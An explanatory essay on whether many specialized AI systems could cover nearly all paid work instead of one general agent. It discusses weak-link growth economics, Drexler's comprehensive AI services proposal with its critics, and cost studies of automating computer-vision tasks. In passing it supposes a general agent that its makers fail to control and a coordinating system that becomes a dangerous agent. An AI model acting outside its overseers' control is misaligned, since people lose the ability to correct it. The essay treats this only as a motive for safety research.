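# Covering every task with many specialized AI systems instead of one general agent

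## What it would mean to cover every task with specialized systems

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a single task, such as reading number plates at a car park exit, while the large language models behind chatbots can draft letters, write computer code and explain tax law. Several AI companies hope to build a single system that could do almost any job a person can, from start to finish and without help. In principle, developers could reach the same goal by building many narrow systems, each good at its own task, and connecting them with ordinary software until together they can do nearly all paid work.

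AI safety researchers care about this alternative because much of their worry concerns an agent that pursues goals across every domain and that its makers might fail to control. If a collection of narrow tools could do the same work, nobody would need to build such an agent to get the economic benefits. The best-known version is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services". Whether anything like it would succeed depends on technology, but the economics has to come first because it determines how much of the work the tools would have to cover.

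### The terms, with a hotel as the example

Running a hotel involves many kinds of work, such as taking bookings, setting room rates, cleaning, cooking breakfast and dealing with burst pipes. The *task space* is the set of all tasks people do for pay across the economy, including tasks that do not exist yet, just as replying to online reviews was not a hotel task in 1980. *Coverage* is the share of the task space that AI systems can do, weighted by economic value. If bookings account for a tenth of the hotel's spending, then even if they fill half the staff handbook, a system that handles every booking covers a tenth of the hotel's work.

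A *specialist system* is an AI system that engineers trained or built for one task or a small family of tasks. The hotel's pricing program is a specialist system. It learned what to charge each night from ten years of reservations, and it cannot answer guests' questions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a famous scientific example. A *role-specialized agent* can look much the same from the outside, but it is a general model restricted to a narrow role by its instructions and tools. For example, the hotel might instruct an ordinary chatbot model to deal only with complaints and give it access only to the reservation records. The model could still write code or explain the French Revolution, but it wouldn't do so in this role.

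When a team of role-specialized agents does well, that is evidence that dividing up the work helps, but not that narrow training is enough, because every agent on the team is a general model assigned a narrow job.

A *general model* is one model that handles a wide range of tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each, such as a chatbot that both translates a hotel's menu and drafts its fire-safety notice. A *general agent* is a single system that pursues open-ended goals across most kinds of task, such as an artificial manager that is told only to make the hotel profitable and then renegotiates the laundry contract, hires a cook and opens a second site. A *portfolio* is a collection of specialist systems meant to cover the task space together. It would include a pricing program, a cleaning robot, a fraud detector, and systems for every other task at the hotel and at every other business.

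The systems in a portfolio have to be connected, and the ways of connecting them differ in how much planning the connecting part does. In a *fixed workflow*, ordinary program code passes work between systems in an order that a programmer set in advance. When a hotel booking comes in, for example, the code charges the card, sends the confirmation and programs the door key. A *router* picks which system handles each request and does no other planning. It sends a message about towels to housekeeping and a message about the bill to accounts. An *orchestrator* is given a goal and plans how to reach it. If the manager asks it to organize a wedding for 120 people in June, it divides the job into rooms, menus, staff and flowers, assigns each piece, checks the results, and makes a new plan if the florist cancels.

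Joining systems always adds overhead. *Integration cost* is the work of making separate systems fit together, which includes connecting them, sharing data, handling exceptions and assigning responsibility. For example, if a hotel's booking system numbers rooms by floor and its key system numbers them by wing, someone must write a translation between the two, and someone must be responsible when a guest can't get into her room. *Coordination cost* is the extra computation, delay and error that build up later, while several systems work on one job. For example, the staffing system might plan a wedding around an outdated menu.

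### Why the last tasks count for so much

Even if the hotel had free and unlimited booking, pricing and billing, it could not take more guests than it had clean rooms for. Cleaning is a *weak link*, a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot substitute for it. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development on this idea in 1993. As Conversable Economist recounts in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Kremer was partly inspired by the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, regardless of how well the other parts worked.

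Economists measure the strength of weak links by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how readily producers shift from one task to another when relative prices change. If σ is 0.3 and the price of booking falls 10 percent relative to cleaning, the amount of booking relative to cleaning rises by only about 3 percent. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so every task is essential and output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some of them. When σ is 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

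At σ = 0, the strictest case, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a hotel spends $100 on the tasks for each guest-night, and AI now does $90 worth of them for free. If the hotel can move the freed people and money into the remaining $10 worth of tasks, the budget that used to buy one guest-night now buys ten. In general, when tasks with cost share *s* become free, the cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to 1 − *s*, and the same resources produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

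The multiplier is 1.02 for a cost share of 2 percent, 10 for 90 percent, and 100 for 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore multiplies output by ten, as much as going from zero to 90 percent. This is why it matters whether narrow systems can cover nearly every task. Nobody doubts that they can do many tasks, but it is uncertain whether they can do the rest, and most of the potential output depends on them.

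The calculation optimistically assumes that the covered tasks cost nothing and that every freed worker can take up the remaining work at once. Receptionists can probably learn to clean rooms, but few can rewire a building. If no workers move to other tasks and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, free booking doesn't increase the hotel's output, because the hotel has the same number of clean rooms as before.

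### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on a model of this kind. Output in their model combines a fixed range of tasks with σ below one. Either labor or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means that a task passes from labor to capital. With σ = 1/2 and equally weighted tasks, the combination takes a simple form:

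1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

Here Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. Two tasks at 10 units each give an output of 5. If the amount of one task becomes infinite, output rises only to 10, the amount of the task that is still scarce.

For any σ below one, they show that making tasks with cost share *s* infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), if the supply of all other tasks stays the same. At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1 and the formula matches the hotel calculation, but for a different reason, because here nobody changes jobs. Their baseline is σ = 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43 and the gains much smaller.

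| Cost share made free | Fixed proportions, freed resources move | σ = 0.3, other inputs stay put |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |

The draft's main example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 1/2 and by less at σ = 0.3. The next example is AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. The draft puts that work at half of labor income, and so a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, it gives a gain of only about 18 percent (the table's 1.19 is the same calculation with different rounding).

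The estimate is also uncertain because it depends heavily on σ. In January 2026 slides from the same project, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 1/2, and the gain from automating all cognitive work was 50 percent. At σ = 3/4, output would more than triple. Jones's essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer, as summarized by Conversable Economist, gives a gain of 19 percent when cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs. The formula yields that figure at σ = 0.2.

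There is decent evidence that σ lies below one. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labor mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still, because those estimates already include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers in American business fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. People bought far more computing but spent a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if computing cannot replace the other things they need. Jones (2026) writes in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive, because somebody still has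 to decide which problem the machine should solve.

To get from one-off gains to a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had advanced. No statistical agency measures this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call the measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The count gives every task equal weight, so it is not coverage in the sense defined above. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from extending machines to new tasks. If businesses had kept adopting better machines but used them only for the tasks already automated in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity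 growth since then would have disappeared.

These figures are uncertain because they depend on an automation rate that ChatGPT supplied. When the two economists halve that rate, the lower bound on the machines' annual advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In their simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, annual growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No economy will have infinite income; the model produces this result when no scarce human task remains to limit growth.

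Long-run growth depends entirely on whether machines take over the last few percent of tasks. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people for good, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which the model sets at half a percent a year. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the two paths are nearly indistinguishable for 75 years, so an observer in the middle of this century could not tell from economic growth whether machines would ever take over those last tasks.

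### Is the past a guide to the remaining tasks?

Both simulations take the pace of future automation from history, and critics think AI has made that history obsolete. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that earlier machines did single tasks, but that about a decade ago AI crossed into learning that transfers from one task to another. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, which the blogger considers too early to show the effect. The blogger expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was the bottleneck.

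The complaint about the pace is strong, and the dates in the simulations deserve little weight, but the weak-link arithmetic mostly holds. Bayesian Investor grants that the model would produce the faster forecast if given the faster assumptions, and expects weak links to persist after 2030, but in things like energy rather than human labor. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is over how soon the remaining tasks will be automated, and Coey concedes that he offers no rival model.

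The slow pace of past automation may be a better guide to what a portfolio of specialized systems could do than to what a general agent could do. Earlier machines such as the combine harvester and the welding robot were specialists too, each useless outside its own job. The argument from generality is that history misleads because AI now learns across tasks, but a portfolio gives up much of that advantage on purpose. The comparison with past automation may therefore hold for portfolios, unless general models turn out to be good at building the specialists.

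Coey's point about bottlenecks supports using a portfolio, since a company that knows which task is its bottleneck can commission a system for it. New kinds of work are a harder problem, because a portfolio also has to handle tasks that nobody listed. The model offers little guidance here, since Jones and Tonetti hold the list of tasks fixed and treat novelties as better ways of doing old ones, as a GPS-guided tractor is a better way to till the soil.

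This raises three questions. The first is whether specialized systems can cover a percentage of tasks in the high nineties, including rare and awkward tasks and new ones that appear next year, before the cost of building them or a lack of training data stops the effort.

Specialized systems also have to be connected, and as long as people do that work, it remains a cost even if the automated tasks become free. Suppose specialized systems take over tasks that make up 99 percent of costs and do them for free, but connecting and supervising the systems costs 4 percent of the old total. The remaining cost is then 5 percent instead of 1 percent, and output grows 20-fold instead of 100-fold. The savings also don't arrive one task at a time, because the payoff from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026).

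A fixed workflow can check in guests but can't plan a wedding, while an orchestrator can do both. An orchestrator that could plan any wedding, lawsuit or bridge, and keep revising the plan until the job was done, would have most of the abilities of a general agent, even if it used only narrow tools.

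## Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could come to do every kind of work better than people as a growing collection of services, without anyone needing to build a single all-purpose agent. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, collects documents he wrote from 2016 to 2018, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers.

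Drexler's proposal is the fullest version of the idea of covering every task with many specialized systems, mainly because it addresses tasks that nobody listed in advance. It does this by including services that make new services.

### What counts as a service

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah condensed this definition in a forum post summarizing Drexler's report and sharing its title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to Shah (2019), a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes text in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished.

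These limits apply to the system's job, and its knowledge can be arbitrarily broad. Drexler expects a translation system to improve if it has learned a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, and he thinks that training it for both quality and efficiency would keep it using that knowledge only to translate. So either a specialist system or a general model with a narrow role can provide a service. This difference matters a great deal for judging whether later events proved Drexler right, but it hardly mattered when he was writing, because one network recognized faces, another played Go, and neither could do the other's job.

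Drexler also separates building a system from using it. He points out that an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve problems brilliantly, although it is natural to think of learning and skill as one thing because people learn on the job. Software developers routinely separate the two. For example, a company can train a driving system on the pooled experience of all its cars, then install a fixed copy in each car that drives without learning. Drexler can therefore put the ability to learn new tasks in one part of the collection of systems and the ability to do them in another.

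### Matching tasks to services

In section 39 of the report, Drexler explains how many narrow systems could together respond to requests as if they were one broad system. He pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Translating a menu, for example, is near translating a wine list and far from unblocking a drain. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

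Drexler thinks that picturing specialized systems as tiles covering a floor of tasks is a useful way to think about broad ability, even if nobody builds software around the idea, and that somebody could. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and molecules into lists of numbers, called vectors or *embeddings*, and similar things get similar numbers. The most common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If both vectors have length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine.

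A toy example uses a space whose three dimensions are sound, machinery and language. A hotel wants a system that uses sound to warn it before its elevator jams, and this request has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). A service that detects worn bearings in factory fans sits at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a service that transcribes speech sits at (0.6, 0, 0.8). The fan service scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the speech service scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the request goes to the fan service. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, which seldom have such clear meanings.

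Tasks and services are different kinds of things, so someone has to train a vector space that represents both. Engineers had already done this for other pairs, such as recipes and photographs of food, so that a picture of a dish could retrieve its recipe. In Drexler's version, a task's position would reflect the kind of work, the subject, the form of the answer, and conditions such as speed or safety. The lookup takes little computation. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba was using this algorithm to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

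Alibaba's experience is good evidence that the lookup would be fast enough, but weaker evidence that it would pick a service that works. A shopper may buy a shoe that is close to the one she wanted, but a fault detector that is nearly right for elevators may be useless. Drexler suggests recording how well each service does each task and training the space on those records, so that distance predicts performance. He proposed this as a direction for experiments and had no results to report.

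### What happens when nothing fits

Suppose the fan service works badly on the elevator, missing two jams and raising the alarm whenever the doors close. Drexler's scheme still offers several options, each slower and more expensive than the one before.

The option that takes the least work is to keep the fan service and train it a little more on recordings of the elevator. It can already tell healthy from unhealthy machine noise, so it may not need many examples.

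If extra training fails, the request goes to a system that trains new services. Drexler draws on *metalearning*, the branch of machine learning in which systems get better at learning new tasks. He imagines a second floor beneath the one with the gaps, whose tiles are services that make other services. One tile might produce fault detectors for any noisy machine. It would train an elevator detector on a few weeks of recordings and the hotel's repair log. The first use requires data, computing time and a wait. The detector then becomes a tile on the upper floor, and the next hotel with an old elevator can use it immediately.

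The training system might fail too, perhaps because the elevator has jammed only four times in ten years and none of the system's methods can learn from four examples. Below it, Drexler places AI research and development systems, whose tiles are broader and more expensive still. They would search through network designs, training algorithms and data sets, and for the elevator they might find a way to learn from simulated breakdowns. These systems would also delegate, using one service to recommend designs and another to choose algorithms. The same kind of matching would find both services.

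A distance calculation can't determine whether the fan service is failing, or when to stop adjusting it and pay for a new one. Drexler's list of development services includes testing systems, monitoring them in use and assessing feedback, which would detect the failure. It is harder to decide how much filling a gap is worth. If thousands of hotels need elevator detectors, the cost of research hardly matters because they all share it, but if only one client needs a task done, and only once, that client has to pay the whole cost.

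### Broad systems made of narrow ones

Matching finds one service for one task, but most large jobs involve many tasks. In section 38, Drexler argues that systems with broad abilities work by coordinating narrower ones, and his main evidence is human organizations. Adam Smith noticed that pin makers produce more when they divide the work. A chemical plant needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Four people can learn these subjects at the same time because each subject depends little on the others, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. The manager who coordinates them needs only some of what each knows.

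Drexler expects the same of machines. A single opaque system running the whole plant would need the same divisions inside it, but engineers would be unable to see them.

Drexler's most striking technical example is a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all started with the same structure but specialized during training in different, often peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. This design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

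This is good evidence for the division of labor but awkward evidence for a portfolio of separate systems, because one general model can contain many specialists. The experts were parts of a single system, and their specialties emerged during training. Nobody decided beforehand that one expert would handle verbs, or could have taken it out and sold it as a verb service.

### Why a single agent would add little

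Drexler says that his collection of AI services would already be a general intelligence. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk he gave before the report came out, he explained that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He argues that no person or machine starts out able to do everything, so general intelligence has to include the ability to acquire new abilities as needed. A collection that can produce a service for any new task has that ability. In his view, anyone who claims that a single agent could do more has either misunderstood CAIS or thinks it can't work.

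Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single system that contains all its abilities, has goals in the world and improves by modifying itself. In Section 12, he argues that such an agent is not worth building. People want particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem, and no single result requires every ability. Meeting new demands does require a way to add abilities, but an AGI agent would need the same machinery hidden inside it. When engineers can see this machinery, they can test each part, reuse the good ones and have independent systems check each other's work. Drexler adds that CAIS can grow step by step out of ordinary research and development, whereas he thought an AGI agent would need conceptual breakthroughs.

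The claim about breakthroughs is the weakest part of the proposal. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't just connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give the pair internet access. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, since nobody had trained the whole system toward one long-term goal.

If Shah is right, Drexler gives good reasons not to build a self-modifying agent with a fixed goal, but those reasons do not rule out a simpler general agent. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought that somebody would probably build AGI anyway unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

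### Where the generality went

If one service in the collection can develop any other, perhaps Drexler has only moved generality into that service rather than eliminating it.

Drexler describes general AI as an open-ended service that provides new services. This moves generality to the service that creates the others, and Shah gives an example of the difference that makes. That service can't edit a genome itself and can only create another service that learns to do it. John Maxwell, another commenter, suspected that generality and goal-directedness are independent, so that every service could run on the same perfectly general learning algorithm without becoming any more of an agent.

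Moving the generality from a single agent to the developer that builds the services may be enough for safety. It does much less to show that the services can cover every task, because the portfolio can only do an unfamiliar task if the developer can build a service for it. Drexler argues that the developer could do this. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks. Since AI research consists of human tasks, he concludes that AI will automate it too, and that the automated research can go on to produce whatever services people ask for.

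The argument is valid, but it assumes the point in doubt, that AI can cover the whole task space. It also doesn't show that narrow systems could do the research. Drexler's evidence was modest. By 2017, software could find better network designs than people had found, but only within a range of options that people defined. He expected defining new ranges to depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler also splits the developer's job into services that interpret requests, suggest ways to meet them, ask for clarification, build and test systems, and upgrade those systems after use. Most of these services could plausibly be narrow, but one that interprets requests has to know something about nearly everything people do. It must work out what a hotelier means by "a jam", what a lawyer means by "a weak precedent" and what a bride means by "an elegant room". Such a system could still be a service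 in Drexler's sense, like the translator that knows chemistry, but it is hard to see how it could be a specialist system.

Some gaps are also hard to fill because there is little data to train on. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai gave the example of predicting how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases, and they may not resemble the next one. He thought a general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but that such a reasoner could also replace many of the narrow services. When he asked how to build a service that makes these predictions, Shah said he couldn't really say, and relied instead on the overall trend of AI doing increasingly complex tasks.

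The trend may well continue, but tasks with hardly any data are likely to be among the last few percent, which matter most for output.

### Tasks that don't come apart

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the proposal with Drexler several times before writing a critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He agrees with parts of the proposal, and finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do them all. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do.

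Ngo doubts that separate services can do everything, because many complex tasks don't split easily into parts. His example is the essay he was writing at the time. For most of it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would pass the result to another that wrote essays.

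Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have parts, but he objects to requiring people to specify what each part does, or even to be able to understand it. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so he expects a system that learns its own divisions to beat one whose divisions an engineer designed. Even on fairly simple tasks, end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole path from raw input to final result, was already outcompeting other approaches. Ngo also remarks that if any useful bit of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and you would learn nothing about a system's safety by calling it a collection of services.

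Drexler gives a partial answer in the report. He doesn't want to divide every task into small pieces, and he writes that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic". One service could therefore write the whole essay, including the understanding it requires, just as one service does a whole translation. Larger jobs can be split along existing divisions of labor. The chemist and the accountant at the plant can pass results to each other because neither needs much of the other's knowledge.

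In a later proposal, the open agency model, Drexler grants that a single agent may be efficient for narrow tasks such as playing a board game or driving a car. He recommends dividing the work for jobs that require many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

This is a decent answer for much of the economy, since firms already divide most large jobs among departments and contractors. But a service that can understand almost any idea well enough to write an essay about it is far broader than a face recognizer, and it raises some of the same worries as a general agent. Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also worries that whatever combines the services could itself become a dangerous agent.

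### Faculties that many services share

Even where tasks can be separated, Ngo expects companies to merge the systems that do them. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. A receptionist and a lawyer both have to read, remember what they were told and guess what other people want. If many services needed the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine those services in one system. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. But Ngo says that such a system would no longer look like a service, and would be the sort of AGI that people were worried about in the first place.

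Drexler would turn an ability that many services need, such as understanding language, into a service that the others call on. A hotel, a law firm and a translator could all use the same language system, and improving it for one of them would benefit the rest. He considers this a form of transfer learning, which means reusing what a system learned for one task on another. A metalearning layer would handle learning new tasks quickly.

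Drexler also denies that merging services into one agent brings the gains people expect. Shah later posted part of an email in which Drexler said an "illusion of simplicity" leads people to believe that agents are naturally more integrated, flexible or efficient. Treating a system as a single agent hides its components, but developers still have to build all of them.

Shah wasn't convinced, because he thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better than structured design wherever it is possible. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected separate services to come first, since they need less computing power, and integrated systems to gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grew.

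One commenter suggested a compromise in which the services would stay separate but train together, with a shared language service learning from the errors of all the services that use it. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum between the two designs, but warned that a language service trained this way would adapt to the particular services around it and become harder for people to interpret.

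Drexler is right that a shared service avoids building the same ability twice. But Ngo and Shah were arguing about which design would perform better, and they were closer to right about that, at least for language. Within a few years, developers had trained single models that could read, write, translate and program.

### Drexler's view in 2023

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, one month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, when GPT-4 was available, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract picture of AI still fitted the world quite well, though he hadn't anticipated at all how the technology would develop.

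Drexler had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology was translating, summarizing, answering medical questions and writing code. He now argued that general abilities can support focused roles, because developers can adapt a general model to a task with extra training or instructions, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) still agreed with much of the report but thought its main problem was its neglect of such general models.

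Drexler conceded the most about single agents. He had argued that putting every ability into one system would make it more complex, and he accepted that language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them, even though he believed that services had made them less valuable.

Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an organized group of task-focused ones. The open agency model keeps planning, decision-making, project management and auditing separate, and he called any simplicity gained by merging them "illusory". He also came to see the matching scheme of section 39 as rather flat, and thought flexible but fairly stable patterns of delegation were closer to what developers were building.

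Whether this vindicates Drexler depends on what counts as a "service". By his definition, a language model that translates a letter and then stops is providing a service, and such services were common in 2023. But many of them came from the same few general models. Much of what Drexler was now describing was a portfolio of agents specialized by role, with specialist systems for tasks such as protein design and robot control. That is compatible with his claim that nobody needs a general agent, but it doesn't show that people can do without a general model, as the picture of a floor covered in small tiles had suggested they could.

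Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models to provide it. From the outside, they would eventually work much like a general agent that does what its users intend. He hoped that their internal divisions would make them easier to monitor and correct, and that their failures would be milder.

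## Computer vision and the cost of building one system per task

Drexler's comparison of specialist systems to small tiles covering a floor leaves out the cost of building each system. Engineers may be able to build a specialist system, but it could cost more than the people it would replace. How much of the task space a portfolio of these systems can cover therefore depends partly on how many tasks are big enough to justify the cost of a separate system.

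In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out what it cost to cover tasks one at a time in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used prices and wages from 2022 and 2023, before businesses could easily buy a general model that answers questions about a photograph, so the study is now best read as a historical record.

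### How the study priced a vision task

The researchers started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations and more than 19,000 tasks. They picked out 190 kinds of activity that a camera and software might handle, such as inspecting items for damage. They went through the resulting 1,922 combinations of task and activity by hand and ended up with 420 vision tasks, 414 of them in American businesses outside farming. They counted interpreting an ultrasound image as a vision task, for example, but not operating the machine.

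They then estimated the cost of building a system to do each task as accurately as a worker has to. In an online survey, people who knew the job reported how accurate a worker must be and what it would cost to collect more training examples. Each task got about nine answers on average. The figures are rough, since few people know how often they make mistakes at one part of their job.

For every task, engineering cost $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single case study of a forecasting project, which did not involve interpreting images.

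The cost of data and training depended on the accuracy required. Under the study's formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples, so a system that is 96 percent accurate costs far more than one that is 92 percent accurate. The formula came from systems that were at most 95 percent accurate, so the researchers had to extrapolate for the about 40 percent of vision tasks that needed higher accuracy.

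Running the finished system cost almost nothing. A rented processor cost $0.34 an hour and could classify about 50 million images in that time.

Finally, the researchers compared the cost of the system over five years with the cost of the labor it would replace. They calculated the labor cost by multiplying workers' pay and benefits by the share of the job the task takes up and by the number of workers who do it. If the system was cheaper, they counted the task as worth automating.

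### The bakery and the rest of the economy

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6 percent of their work. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, but maintaining it would cost 17 times as much. Over five years, at the study's 5 percent discount rate, the engineering would cost about $2.9 million and the system would save about $65,000 in wages. Even with free data and computing, the bakery would need more than 200 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

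Like the bakery, most businesses would not save enough to justify building their own systems for most vision tasks. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of wages at American businesses outside farming, and only 23 percent of those wages went to tasks worth automating if each firm built its own systems. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

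If one system did each task for the entire country, the share worth automating would rise from 23 to 88 percent. Sharing systems within each industry would achieve most of that gain. The main obstacle was therefore that thousands of firms would each have to pay for the same system. The difficulty or small scale of the work mattered much less.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, even though O*NET groups the two tasks together. Firms may refuse to hand over their data, and a seller has to persuade each firm to change how it works. In *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings, members of the team predicted an early burst of automation where it was already profitable, followed by a slower phase in which further tasks would wait for new business models or much lower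 costs.

### What general models have changed

The study already assumed that engineers would start from a pretrained model and adapt it to the task. Today's vision-language models, which take pictures and written questions together, often need no adapting. A baker can photograph a sack of flour and ask whether it looks spoiled, without anyone collecting training examples. If each check costs a cent and the bakers make 100 checks a day, they would spend less than $400 a year, so the bakery can now afford to consider such a system. Somebody still has to mount the camera, test the model on spoiled flour, and decide what happens when its answer is uncertain.

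Svanberg and colleagues tested a scenario close to this one. Their "bare-bones" version assumed free data and computing and cut engineering costs to $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year for maintenance, or about $720,000 over five years. The share worth automating rose only to 49 percent, because many firms have too little of any one vision task to justify even a small engineering team. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for tasks that a general model can do without customization, since the bakery can subscribe to one without employing engineers.

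The researchers also argued that general models would not replace specialized ones. They gave the example of a manufacturer of industrial parts that wanted to recognize its own products in customers' photographs of broken ones. The maker of a general model seemed unlikely ever to have enough pictures of those products. This objection has weakened for firms that can show a general model their catalogue along with the customer's photograph, but it still applies where nobody has photographed the products.

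Two years later, some of the same researchers considered systems that can do part of a task and leave the rest to a person (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, 2026). They assume that a worker's time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so a system that narrows 500 possible species down to three saves a zoologist most of the work. To find out what accuracy costs, they trained a vision model in 80 configurations, varying the model size, the amount of data and the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, a small system could replace 80 percent of the labor and a medium-sized one 91 percent. With 500, the figures were 35 and 75 percent.

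In this version, a firm acting alone would find it worth automating work that accounts for 10.8 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision could do. If one system served the whole economy, the share would be 99.6 percent.

The two studies use different methods, so the fall from 23 to 10.8 percent doesn't mean that the technology got worse. Li and colleagues took their prices for engineers, data and computing from the earlier study. The largest model they trained had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and only sorted images into categories. Neither study measures how much general vision-language models have lowered costs.

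Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome. Their results support this only for firms that build a system alone, where partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. When one system serves everyone, 95.8 percent of the pay goes to tasks that are worth automating completely.

### A thousand tasks

An example shows why sharing costs matters so much. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and automating the *k*th would save $1 billion/*k* a year. Automating the first would save $1 billion, the tenth $100 million and the last $1 million. Suppose also that a custom system for each task costs $10 million a year, including the cost of building it, spread over its life.

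Only the first 100 tasks are worth automating, because the hundredth saves exactly $10 million. Those 100 are worth $5.19 billion a year and all 1,000 are worth $7.49 billion, so custom systems cover about 69 percent of the value. The other 900 are worth $2.3 billion together, an average of about $2.6 million.

If a shared base model cuts the cost of adapting a system to each task to $1 million a year, every task at least breaks even.

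| | Separate custom systems | Systems adapted from a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per task | $10 million | $1 million |
| Tasks worth automating | 100 | 1,000 |
| Yearly savings | $5.19 billion | $7.49 billion |
| Yearly cost, excluding the base | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of value covered | 69% | 100% |

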